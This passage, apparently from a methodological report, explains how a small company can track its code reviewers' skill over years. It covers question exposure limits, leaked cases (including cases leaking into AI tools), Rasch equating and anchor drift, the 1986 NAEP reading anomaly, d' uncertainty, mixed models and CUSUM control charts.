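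*Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) describes two ways to keep exposure down. The software can choose at random from a group of suitable questions, or it can apply a separate limit to each question. Sympson and Hetter presented a well-known rule for setting such limits in 1985. Let *P* be the probability that the software selects a case for a test-taker, and *r* the exposure that the testers permit. Once the software has selected the case, it shows it with probability

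min(1, *r*/*P*),

and otherwise moves on to another case. Suppose *r* is 20% and the software selects a case for 60% of test-takers. It then shows the case one time in three, so 20% of people see it. If the software selects a case for only 10% of people, it shows it every time.

Holding back popular cases makes the software select other cases more often, which changes their *P*. Testers therefore simulate many tests, recalculate the limits and repeat until exposure stays within bounds. The rule reduces overuse, but *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) warns that it may not increase the use of neglected questions.

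These methods suit large pools of questions and large numbers of test-takers who don't know each other. A test of *n* cases with a cap of *r* needs a pool of at least *n*/*r* cases. The example company would need 200/0.20, or 1,000, cases for a single session, nearly as many as it needs for three years of rotation. Even then, four of the 24 reviewers could see each case and tell the other 20 about it. The software also needs good estimates of each case's difficulty, which the company can't get from so few people. If the reviewers are about equally able, the software will also tend to choose the same cases for all of them.

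*Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) tried adaptive testing with a pool of only 30 physics questions. In simulated five-question tests, limiting how often each question appeared and balancing topics raised the average error in the ability estimates from 0.277 to 0.317. Many questions still went unused for a whole semester. A company with a few dozen reviewers will usually do better to give everyone the same cases in the same week and then stop using all of those cases for a while.

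### Rewriting cases

The company can get more test cases by rewriting old ones, but superficial changes help little. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that when retest questions differ from the originals only on the surface, scores often rise almost as much as they do with identical questions. Renaming the variables in a faulty program is therefore not enough. Putting the same kind of fault into a different program is better, because reviewers have to find it again. The new case may be easier or harder than the old one, so testers should try it out as they would any other.

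In another kind of variant, the tester reverses the correct answer by repairing the fault in a familiar change and leaving everything else alone. A reviewer who flags the repaired change from memory raises a false alarm. If reviewers who saw the faulty version flag 25% of the repaired cases, while recruits who never saw it flag 10%, some of the experienced reviewers are probably answering from memory.

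Software can produce variants quickly. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2026), a handbook chapter, cites a study in which automatically generated questions performed much like other questions, though it adds that few exam programmes use the method yet. An AI model could write 20 versions of a code change in minutes, but someone would still have to verify the answer to each, which takes more work than generating them.

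### What feedback costs

Reviewers need to know what they got wrong, because mistaken beliefs can last for years. When people retook the imaging exam after a median of nearly ten years and missed a question they had missed before, they chose the same wrong answer 65.7% of the time. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a piece of code is safe will go on approving code like it at work. Fraundorf and colleagues also find that people learn more from tests when they get feedback afterward.

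But once the company has explained the answer to a case, it can't use that case to test the same people again. Explaining all 200 cases after each of the two yearly tests uses up 400 a year, so none are left to bring back after three years. Explaining 20 per test uses up only 40 a year. Telling reviewers only how they did on each type of error, such as that they caught 21 of 30 security faults, uses up none, but it doesn't show them what they missed.

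Having two series makes the choice easier. The company can explain every case in the current series, since those cases will soon be out of date. For the fixed series, it can report results by type of error and use other examples, such as retired cases, to teach the faults people missed.

### Finding leaked cases

A case has leaked when reviewers know the answer without working it out. Leakage is one cause of *difficulty drift*, a change in how hard a given case is. If the reviewers' true catch rate falls from 80% to 70% while a fifth of the faulty cases leak, the measured rate falls only to 76%. Leaks are especially harmful in cases that link one version of a test to another.

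The company can't notice leaks without a record of who saw each case, when they saw it, and how well they did. *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025), a set of guidelines for American medical boards, rates this kind of tracking among the easiest and cheapest security measures.

A reviewer who gives a correct answer unusually fast may have recognised the case, for example if they find a subtle fault in two minutes when they normally need 20. Raymond and colleagues found that candidates who retook an identical exam finished sooner than those who took a parallel one, but other studies found hardly any difference. In Babcock and Siegel's study, ordinary repeat candidates' average time on repeated questions changed by less than a second, and in Tang and Schultz's, repeat candidates spent about eight seconds longer on tasks that took 900 seconds on average.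 Reviewers also get faster as they become more skilled, so the company should compare each person's times on old cases with their times on new ones.

If the test runs over two weeks, people who take it in the second week may have heard about it from those who took it in the first. The company can compare the two groups if it assigns people to weeks at random. With a team this small, it will learn more from the average over all the cases than from any single case. Suppose 12 reviewers take the test each week, and each has a two-thirds chance of judging any given case correctly. In about 13 cases out of 200, chance alone would lead at least four more reviewers to judge correctly in the second week than in the first.

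The best check compares exposed cases with fresh ones. The company writes a batch of cases, chooses at random which to use now, and keeps the rest sealed. Suppose a later test includes 50 exposed and 50 fresh faulty cases. If reviewers catch 84% of the exposed faults and 74% of the fresh ones, exposure has probably inflated their score, and 74% is the better estimate of their ability. If catch rates typically vary by about 20 points from case to case, the margin of error on this gap is about eight points either way. A five-point gap could therefore be due to chance, and adding more reviewers would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few cases.

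A higher catch rate on an old case can also come from a real improvement in skill. If the company has just trained everyone to spot missing permission checks, reviewers will do better on both old and new cases with that fault.

Some leaks are deliberate. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* describes a lawsuit over about 100 questions stolen from the American bar exam. The court found substantial overlap between a test-preparation company's questions and the real ones. Reviewers will have more reason to copy or share cases if they could lose their role over a poor result.

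### Cases that leak into AI tools

AI tools can also gain access to the answers. In an aided test, the tool has to read the cases, and its provider may keep them and use them to train the next version. A case taken from public code may already have been in the tool's training data, along with the correction. An assistant that can search the company's files may find the answer key. Reviewers may also paste cases into a chatbot during an unaided test. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI when they were not supposed to.

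A tool that has already been exposed to the test cases will perform better on them than on new work. This raises the aided score but not the unaided score. If reviewers are losing skill at the same time, the company may conclude that a better tool is making up for the loss, when the gain comes only from the tool's earlier exposure to the answers.

After each update, the company should therefore run the tool alone on both exposed and fresh cases. It can also give the tool old cases with the fault removed. If the tool still reports that exact fault, it is probably reproducing something from its training data or stored files. Testers can also compare the tool's scores on cases from before and after the date when the model's training data ends. A higher score on the older cases suggests a leak, although the older faults may simply be easier to find.

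To prevent such leaks, the company can choose a provider whose contract forbids it to keep or train on the cases, switch off any memory the tool carries between sessions, and store the answers where no AI system can search. It should also record each case's exposure to tools separately from its exposure to people. A case that testers have run through the tool may no longer be fresh for the tool's next version, but it can still be used to test unaided reviewers who have never seen it.

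## Making scores from different test versions comparable

A company that rests or retires test cases needs several versions of its test, and it has to separate differences in difficulty between versions from changes in its reviewers' ability. Exam boards do this with a statistical method called equating, using data from thousands of candidates. A company with 24 reviewers usually does better to prepare several versions at once and assign cases to each version at random.

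### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Wright and Bell (1981), in *Rasch Item Banking*, call raw scores "test-bound", because they allow comparisons only between people who took exactly the same items. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gets round this by placing people and cases on a single scale. It uses the same formula as testers can use when trying out cases, but with the discrimination *a* fixed at 1, so the probability that a reviewer judges a case correctly is

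P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where the ability θ and the difficulty b are both in units called logits. The chance is 73% for a reviewer one logit above the case and 80% for one 1.39 logits above it. The two-parameter model gives each case its own *a*, which is more realistic but takes far more data to estimate.

Reviewers' success rate depends only on the difference between their ability (θ) and the difficulty of the cases (b). If reviewers lose 0.3 logits of ability, their success rate on a given set of cases falls from 80% to about 75%. It falls by the same amount if their ability stays the same and the cases become 0.3 logits harder. The verdicts alone can't show which happened, so every equating method requires an assumption about either the reviewers or the cases.

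The Rasch model also scores each verdict only as right or wrong, which mixes sensitivity with the response criterion. The company should therefore equate the faulty and sound cases separately and look at both results. The examples below use only the faulty cases and, to keep the arithmetic simple, treat cases of the same kind as equally hard.

### Three ways to connect two versions

The easiest method assumes that successive groups of people are equally able. If the average falls from 80 on the old version to 72 on the new one, testers conclude that the new version is eight points harder and add eight points to everyone's score. This assumption can be reasonable for a large exam whose new candidates come from the same schools each year. But the method cannot detect a decline in ability, because testers would attribute any drop in the average to a harder test and correct for it.

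A software setting could lead a company to assume, without noticing, that its team's average ability hasn't changed. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, recommend keeping the candidates' average ability constant when re-estimating the difficulty of questions, to limit the effect on their scores. If the company did this every year with the same team, the team's measured average would stay at its starting value however much skill the team lost.

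The company also cannot assume that two versions are comparable just because the same 24 people took both. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* points out that this design controls for stable differences between people, but not for changes in their ability between the two sittings.

Testers can include the same cases, called anchors, in both versions and assume that their difficulty hasn't changed. Suppose the first version has 100 faulty cases, all with a difficulty of 0, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Their ability is then 1.39. Two years later, the company repeats 40 of these cases as anchors and adds 60 new ones. Reviewers catch 75% of the anchors and 65% of the new cases.

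The testers first keep the anchors at their old difficulty of 0. The reviewers' 75% success rate on cases of that difficulty means an ability of 1.10, so they have lost 0.29 logits. The testers then use this ability to work out how hard the new cases are. Someone with an ability of 1.10 catches 65% of cases with a difficulty of 0.48, so the new cases are about half a logit harder than the old ones. The raw score fell 11 points, from 80 to 69, but the reviewers would have scored 75 on the original version, so only five of those points reflect a loss of skill.

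This calculation preserves a real decline, provided that the anchors are as hard as they were two years earlier.

If the company establishes the answers to a large pool of cases at the outset and splits the pool at random, it doesn't need anchors or a model. To make three versions of the fixed series, it could prepare 300 faulty and 300 sound cases, sort them by type of error, and divide each type randomly among the versions. No version is then systematically harder than another, because the same people wrote and checked all the cases before anyone knew which version each would go into.

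Some versions will still be harder by chance. If catch rates vary by about 20 percentage points from case to case, the margin of error on the difference between two versions with 100 faulty cases each is about 5.5 points either way. Dividing each type of case evenly among the versions should reduce this somewhat. When the company reuses the first version after three years, it can compare the new and original results on exactly the same cases, which removes this source of error.

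The company can also cancel out the difference in difficulty sooner. In the first year, a randomly chosen half of the reviewers take version A and the rest take version B, and in the second year they swap. If B is four points harder, the half that took A first will appear to have declined by four points more than it did, and the other half by four points less, so the team's average change is still correct. However, each half has a year to hear about its next test from colleagues. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much the reviewers talk about their work.

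Testers should plan such arrangements before the first session. *Booklet Designs in Large-scale Assessments* (2009), a guide to dividing a pool of questions between test booklets, warns that a poor design can substantially bias estimates of difficulty and ability. For example, if the company gave version A to its senior reviewers and version B to its recruits, it couldn't tell whether B was harder or the recruits were weaker.

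Random splitting makes test versions comparable at the start, but it can't keep them comparable. A case stored for three years may involve a programming library that has since become widely known or is now rarely used.

### How leaked anchors hide a decline

Suppose the reviewers' ability falls by 0.3 logits over two years, while the anchors leak and become 0.3 logits easier for them. The two changes cancel out, so the reviewers still catch 80% of the anchors. The testers believe the anchors are as hard as before, so they report that ability hasn't changed.

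The mistake then spreads to the new cases. Suppose their true difficulty is 0.50. Reviewers catch 64% of them, as expected given the reviewers' true ability of 1.09. But the testers think the reviewers' ability is 1.39, so they conclude that the new cases have a difficulty of 0.80. Two years later, the company replaces the leaked anchors with these cases.

| Year | True ability | True difficulty of anchors | Recorded difficulty of anchors | Anchors caught | Reported ability |
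|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.09 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 64% | 1.39 |

In year 5, none of the anchors has leaked, but the reported ability is still wrong because the error is now part of the scale. If the reviewers lost another 0.3 logits of ability and there was another leak of the same size, the reported ability would remain at 1.39, but the reviewers would catch only 69% of the original faults.

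*Creating K-12 adaptive test*, a study of the scales behind a large American school testing programme, describes how the initial error can arise even without a leak, when new questions measure something slightly different from the old ones. The new questions may then appear a little easier than they are, which hardly matters in their first year. But testers use them to calibrate the next batch, so that batch's difficulty estimates are slightly worse, and after several years the whole scale may have shifted.

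*Rasch Scale Stability in the Presence of Item Parameter and Trait Drift* (2012) examined programmes that link their tests through common questions. It found that a Rasch scale may remain stable for 12 to 18 years when the questions drift little and changes in ability are small to moderate. That period was much shorter with substantial drift or large changes in ability. The company can't count on the longer period, because it is worried about a large change in ability.

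### Looking for anchors that have changed

To check for drift, testers compare each anchor's recorded difficulty with the difficulty estimated from the latest results. The difference is called displacement. O'Neill and colleagues explain that if an anchor's difficulty has changed drastically, certification boards re-estimate its difficulty and stop using it to connect versions.

Question difficulties can be very stable when test conditions don't change. The American certification board for nurse anaesthetists replaced a single exam with quarterly online questions. It flags a question if its displacement is at least 0.75 logits and more than twice its standard error. This rule flagged only 4.5% of 782 questions (Chadha, Deutz and Muckle, *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, 2025). The correlation between the old and new difficulties was 0.96, against 0.56 for the family medicine questions. Unlike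 the family doctors, the nurses had similar time limits in both formats and could not use outside sources in either.

Other large programmes also find that few questions drift. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021) examined tests for American schoolchildren using a check called the robust Z, which flagged 4.2% to 6.9% of questions, depending on the subject. Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016) mentions that NAEP, an American school assessment, recalibrated three of 195 long-term reading questions in 1994 because they no longer seemed to work as before.

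The robust Z shows both how such checks work and what they miss. For each anchor, testers calculate *d*, the change in its apparent difficulty, and then

z = (*d* − median *d*) / (0.74 × interquartile range of *d*).

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the changes. Testers subtract the median because a loss of ability makes every case look harder by the same amount, and they don't want that to flag every case. But if all the anchors leak and become 0.3 logits easier, the subtraction removes that change too. Every anchor then gets a z of 0, so the check flags none of them.

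It can even flag the wrong cases. Suppose 16 of 20 anchors have leaked and become 0.6 logits easier, while the other four haven't changed. The median change is then −0.6, and relative to that, the four unchanged anchors appear to have become 0.6 logits harder. If the testers discard those four, only leaked anchors will remain.

Adding more test sessions doesn't reveal drift if all the anchors drift together, because the results in each round are the same as if the reviewers' ability had changed. Adding 0.3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every predicted result, unchanged. DeMars (2004), in *Detection of item parameter drift over multiple test administrations*, simulated three to five rounds of testing in which only some questions changed, either gradually or suddenly. Two of the three methods nearly always detected the drift.

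For the same reason, it is only slightly reassuring if about as many anchors have become harder as easier. Part of that balance is an artefact of how displacement is calculated, according to *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*.

The company therefore needs information from outside the anchors. It can give reviewers sealed cases from the original random split, give the anchors to people who have never seen them, or compare reviewers with different histories. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, point out that most simulations wrongly make a leaked question easier for everybody, when only those who have seen it benefit. If six reviewers joined after the anchors were last used and find them harder relative to the other cases than their colleagues do, the colleagues may be remembering the answers. With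 only six people, this is weak evidence, and the comparison is uninformative if they have heard about the anchors from their colleagues.

Anchors can also become easier even if nobody leaks them. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that became easier for pupils between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the news covered acid rain more, not because pupils were better at science. Similarly, a widely reported security breach might teach every reviewer to spot one particular flaw. They would also get better at catching that flaw at work, but an anchor containing it would exaggerate their ability to find other flaws.

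### The 1986 reading scores

NAEP's 1986 reading results are a well-known example of a test showing a decline that probably didn't happen. Haertel recounts that 17-year-olds' scores had fallen too sharply since 1984 to be credible. Nine-year-olds' scores had also fallen, though by less, while 13-year-olds' scores had risen slightly.

The programme's staff looked for evidence outside the reading test. Scores in other subjects seemed normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen similar declines in reading. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, Rothman (1988) quotes the programme's director as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". The staff considered explanations ranging from sampling errors to the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day when some pupils took the test.

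Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the anomaly, but not the many changes to how the programme had run the test. They concluded that the existing data were not enough to tell how much difference those changes had made.

A separate panel of experts, which Haertel chaired, also blamed the changes. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*. The panel also suspected that the 1984 results had been unusually high. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have harmed weaker readers. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

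The programme settled much of the argument by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988. Because the two tests were given in the same year, a general change in reading ability could not explain a difference in their results. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, which advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the analysis found that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context.

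Chall was therefore partly right. There had been a decline, but it was much smaller than the first results suggested. NAEP still did not publish the 1986 results, and Haertel writes that they may never be fully explained. The main suspected causes are that questions had moved to different places in the booklets and that pupils' answers depended on which questions came before.

The anchors in this case became harder even though their wording stayed the same. The example company could create a false decline in the same way by putting its anchors at the start of the first test and at the end of the second, when reviewers are tired. It should keep them in the same positions, next to the same cases. When it has to change something, such as the software that displays the cases, it can run the old and new arrangements side by side, as NAEP did. For example, each reviewer could judge a random half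 of the cases in the old arrangement and the other half in the new one.

### What 24 reviewers cannot calibrate

An exam board can detect a change in a question's difficulty because thousands of people answer it. If *N* people judge a case and a share *p* of them get it right, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is roughly

1 / √(*N* × *p*(1 − *p*)).

The estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value. The table gives the standard error for a case that 70% of people get right.

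| People who judge the case | Standard error, in logits |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 0.45 |
| 160 | 0.17 |
| 960 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 |
| 15,000 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show the typical range that O'Neill and colleagues report for scored questions in the family medicine exam. The board tries out new questions on 160 to 960 people. With 24 reviewers, a case's true difficulty could easily be 0.9 logits above or below the estimate, three times the decline in the example above. The company therefore can't tell whether one anchor has become 0.3 logits easier.

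By the rules of thumb in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994), about 30 people are enough to place a question within one logit of its true difficulty with 95% confidence, and about 100 to place it within half a logit. Linacre suggests 250 when the stakes are high. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* cites a recommendation of at least 500 responses per question for the two-parameter model, which is more than the company can collect.

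Small groups can still produce useful scores for people. When Lunz and Bergstrom recalibrated an exam with 30, 50 or 100 candidates, the estimated question difficulties were unstable, but no candidate's estimated ability moved by more than about 0.3 logits, because the errors in difficulty largely cancelled out over the whole test. This is reassuring for a company that wants to compare its reviewers with one another in a single session, but less so if it wants to know whether the whole team has slipped by 0.3 logits.

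The errors also partly cancel when testers use many anchors. If each anchor's difficulty is estimated with a standard error of 0.45 logits in each of two sessions, the estimated change in its difficulty has a standard error of about 0.63 logits. Averaging over 40 anchors reduces this to 0.63/√40, or about 0.1 logits. This is the *linking error*, the uncertainty in placing one version on the scale of another.

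A single linking error of 0.1 is tolerable, but it grows if the company links each version only to the one before it. Independent errors add up as squares, so after eight links the total is

√8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28 logits.

The margin of error is about twice that, or 0.55 logits either way. A company that compared the ninth version of its test with the first through such a chain could miss a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, which is 0.54 logits, even if no anchor has leaked.

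Wright and Bell describe loops of tests as well as chains. The second version might share some cases with the first, the third with the second, and the first with the third. The differences in difficulty around the loop should add up to zero. If the second version is 0.2 logits harder than the first, and the third is 0.1 harder than the second, then the third should be 0.3 harder than the first. If a direct comparison shows it to be 0.7 harder, at least one link is wrong. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between the direct and expected differences could be chance, since three links with errors of 0.1 each give a combined error of 0.17.

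### Options for a small organisation

The company can avoid a long chain by keeping a set of anchor cases secret and using them rarely. It might set aside 40 faulty and 40 sound cases and give them to reviewers only in years 1, 4 and 7, with no feedback. It can then compare year 7 directly with year 1. For a team that catches about 70% of the faults, an error of 0.1 logits is about two percentage points, so the company could detect a fall of five points on these 40 faults.

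O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the best anchors are questions that many people answered the last time they appeared. For the company, these would be cases that the whole team judged in the first year. It should prefer cases that don't depend on a particular product or library, which are less likely to become dated. Rare use of the anchors reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them. Three years between sessions is also a long time to wait for a warning, but the randomly split versions can provide a rougher result in the years between.

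A company could also share cases with other organisations. If ten companies with 24 reviewers each used the same cases, 240 people would judge each one, and the standard error of its estimated difficulty would fall from 0.45 to 0.14 logits. The companies wouldn't need identical tests. *Harmonizing measurements* describes how a few shared items can put different instruments on one scale, and its simulations include shared items whose difficulty varies between groups. That is a serious risk here, because a fault in payment code may be routine at a bank and unfamiliar at a games company.

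Sharing also means that more people can leak the cases, and companies may be unwilling to show one another their code and their AI's mistakes. If reviewers across the industry are losing skill, assuming that the pooled group is equally able each year would hide the decline at all ten companies. The partners need to keep the case difficulties from the first year or check the cases in some other way.

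The company could instead pay a group of outsiders to take both versions within a few weeks, with half taking the old version first and half the new. Their ability will hardly change in that time, so any difference in their scores comes from the versions. With 30 outsiders, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.3 points either way, less than half the margin with random splitting. But each outsider would have to judge 400 cases, which at 20 minutes a case is more than three weeks' work.

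Similarly, when the American Board of Family Medicine introduced its online assessment, it recruited doctors who had recently passed the one-day exam to take the new assessment too, with no risk of failing (O'Neill, Newton and colleagues, 2019, *Using the Family Medicine Certification Longitudinal Assessment to Make Summative Decisions*). The board worried that some volunteers would not take the assessment seriously and others would look up every answer. Paid outsiders could cause the same problems, so the company should supervise them and check how long they spend on each case.

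A company can reduce the cost by using outsiders only to check for leaks, because they then need to take only one version of the test. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the anchors but only 75% of the new cases, while 30 outsiders catch 70% of both. The anchors are easier only for people inside the company, which suggests that the anchors have leaked. A five-point difference is just larger than the margin of error for groups of this size. Outsiders may also find some cases harder because they don't know the company's conventions, so testers should give them the same written instructions and documentation that reviewers have.

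The company can rely on comparisons between cases that the same outsiders judge within the same few weeks, but it should not treat outsiders' scores as a fixed standard from year to year. Outsiders it hires in five years may have worked with AI throughout their careers, and their skills may have changed as much as those of its own reviewers.

With 24 reviewers, the random split is the best place to start, because it requires little beyond preparing the cases early and doesn't depend on any estimate of difficulty. The secret anchors add a direct comparison over many years, and outsiders are worth paying for when the company suspects a leak or has to replace most of its cases. The company should keep every reviewer's verdict on every case, not only the equated scores. If it discovers in year 6 that an anchor had leaked by year 3, it can remove that anchor and recalculate all the later results.

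## Telling a real decline from chance and staff turnover

A reviewer will rarely get the same score on two equally hard versions of a test. For one person judging 200 cases, the random variation is about as large as a serious loss of skill. The company can see such a loss sooner by combining results from many people or sessions, but the combined figures also change when people join or leave.

### One reviewer, two tests

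Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty cases one year and 70% the next, with 10% false alarms both times. The reviewer's d' falls from 2.12 to 1.81, a drop of 0.32 before rounding. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, the company needs the standard error of d', which is the typical distance between a measured d' and the true one. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a widely used approximation:

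SE² ≈ H(1 − H) / (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ × φ(z(F))²).

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ is the number of faulty cases and n₂ is the number of sound ones. The function φ gives the height of the standard bell curve at a point, which is 0.28 for a hit rate of 80% and 0.18 for a false-alarm rate of 10%. With 100 cases of each kind, the two terms are 0.020 and 0.029, so the standard error is √0.050, or 0.22. The standard error for the second year is nearly the same. When errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the change is about 0.31.

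The drop is therefore about as large as its standard error. If the reviewer's ability had not changed, chance would produce a rise or fall of this size about three times in ten. A conventional significance test, which requires a change of at least 1.96 standard errors, would detect a true decline from 80% to 70% only about one time in six.

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real change. For 80% power, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.87. This reviewer's catch rate would have to fall from 80% of faults to about half for the company to have that chance of noticing. To detect the fall from 80% to 70% with the same power, the company would need about 1,500 cases in each test, which is 500 hours of work at 20 minutes a case.

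Adding sound cases helps more than adding faulty ones when false alarms are rare. Gan and Gan calculate that for staff who catch half the errors and flag 5% of sound work, increasing the sound cases from 100 to 400 lowers the standard error of d' from 0.25 to 0.16.

The company should also use the same number of cases each year, because d' tends to come out slightly too high on short tests. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, simulated 5,000 experiments comparing two equally able groups, one with 20 cases of each kind and the other with 80. The group with fewer cases appeared significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Shortening the test could therefore hide part of a decline.

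The approximation is accurate enough with 100 cases of each kind and a d' near 2, but it can badly overstate the uncertainty when reviewers make very few mistakes. Suero and colleagues instead recommend Miller's exact method, which uses the probability of every possible number of hits and false alarms.

### What 24 reviewers add

If all 24 reviewers take both tests and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of their average change is 0.31/√24, or 0.06. The company would then have 80% power to detect an average drop of 0.18, which is roughly a fall from 80% to 75%.

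But the reviewers' errors are related if everyone sees the same cases. When a version happens to contain harder faults, all 24 scores fall together, and averaging them does not remove the error. If catch rates vary by about 20 percentage points from case to case, two versions with 100 different faulty cases each will differ by chance with a standard error of about 0.1 in d'. That raises the standard error of the team's average change to about 0.12, and the smallest drop the company can reliably detect to 0.33. Even a thousand reviewers would barely lower these figures, because the number of cases sets the limit. A company that ignored this and used a standard error of 0.06 would find a statistically significant change about three times in ten when the reviewers' skill had not changed.

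Repeating the same cases removes the error caused by differences in difficulty between test versions, as long as the cases have not become easier or harder over time. Having half of the team take the versions in the opposite order also removes this error.

Reviewers may also decline at different rates. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) splits the standard error of a group's average d' into real differences between people and measurement error. The same split works for changes:

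SE of the average change = √((s² + e²)/N),

where s is the spread of people's true changes, e is the measurement error in one person's change and N is the number of people. If s is 0.3 and e is 0.31, the standard error for 24 reviewers is 0.09 instead of 0.06. More cases would reduce e but not s.

The larger figure applies if the company wants to know what will happen to reviewers in general, including those it hires later. If it only wants to know whether its present 24 have declined on average, the differences between them add no uncertainty, because it has tested all of them. But the average can miss a decline in some reviewers. If six each lose 0.32 and the other 18 lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.08, which is too little to detect.

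### Mixed models

A mixed model analyses each verdict separately and estimates the differences between reviewers and between cases at the same time. For this test, the probability that a reviewer flags a case *t* years after the first session could be

P = Φ((d' + *g* × *t*) × *s* − (c + *b* × *t*) + *v*).

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The value of *s* is +½ for a faulty case and −½ for a sound one. Each reviewer has their own starting d' and c, and their own yearly change in d' (*g*) and in c (*b*). Each case has its own *v*, how suspicious it looks compared with others of its kind. The model treats these reviewer and case values as *random effects*, meaning draws from bell curves whose averages and spreads it estimates from the data. The average of *g* is the team's yearly change in sensitivity.

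The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to fit models of this kind with free software. These models need no arbitrary correction to handle missing results or reviewers who raise no false alarms.

Including case effects also prevents greater variation among faults from being mistaken for a decline in reviewers' ability. Suppose that reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each fault in the first version. In the second version, half of the faults look one standard deviation more suspicious than before, and half look one standard deviation less suspicious. Reviewers then catch 97% of the first half and 44% of the second, or about 70% overall. Calculated in the usual way, d' falls from 2.12 to 1.81, even though the reviewers are as able as before and the faults are equally suspicious on average.

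The model also pulls each reviewer's estimated change toward the team average. Suppose the team's average d' has fallen by 0.3, the true changes have a spread of 0.2, and one reviewer's measured d' has fallen by 0.9. Most of that reviewer's extra decline is probably bad luck, so the model would estimate the true fall at about 0.5. This adjustment is needed because even if nobody's ability had changed, the unluckiest of 24 reviewers would typically appear to have lost about 0.6.

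A mixed model can't make up for a poor design. If every case in the second year is new, the model's results depend on the assumption that the new cases are, on average, as hard as the old ones. With 24 reviewers, it also gives only a rough estimate of how much the true changes vary between reviewers.

### Control charts

Comparing two yearly tests makes the company wait a year for an answer. It could instead spread its cases over short monthly sessions and plot the team's d' on a control chart, a tool from manufacturing for detecting when a process has changed. The simplest kind flags any single result more than three standard deviations from the usual level. This works well for detecting sudden, large changes, but a gradual loss of skill may never produce a monthly result that extreme.

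A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls. Each month, the company calculates *x*, which is how far the result lies below the baseline in standard deviations, and updates a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + *x* − *k*).

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up, and the total *S* never goes below zero, so good months can't offset later bad ones. The chart signals when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the change the user most wants to detect.

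In the made-up series below, the baseline is 2.12 and monthly results normally have a standard deviation of 0.20, mostly because each month has different cases. The company wants to detect a drop of one standard deviation, so *k* is 0.5. The threshold is 3.

| Month | Team's d' | *x* | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.16 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
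| 5 | 1.92 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.80 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.86 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The chart signals in month 10. No month was more than 1.6 standard deviations below the baseline, so the simpler chart would have shown nothing unusual. The total was last at zero in month 4, which suggests that the decline began around month 5. The average since then is 1.92, or 0.20 below the baseline. This probably overstates the decline a little, because the chart is most likely to signal after chance has lowered several results in a row.

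A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. The table shows approximate averages for a chart that detects only declines, with *k* set to 0.5.

| Threshold *h* | Months to a false alarm if nothing has changed | Months to detect a drop of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 |
| 3 | 118 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |

With a threshold of 3, false alarms are almost ten years apart on average, but there is still about a one-in-four chance of at least one in the first three years. If the company kept a separate chart for each of its 24 reviewers, it could expect a false alarm about every five months.

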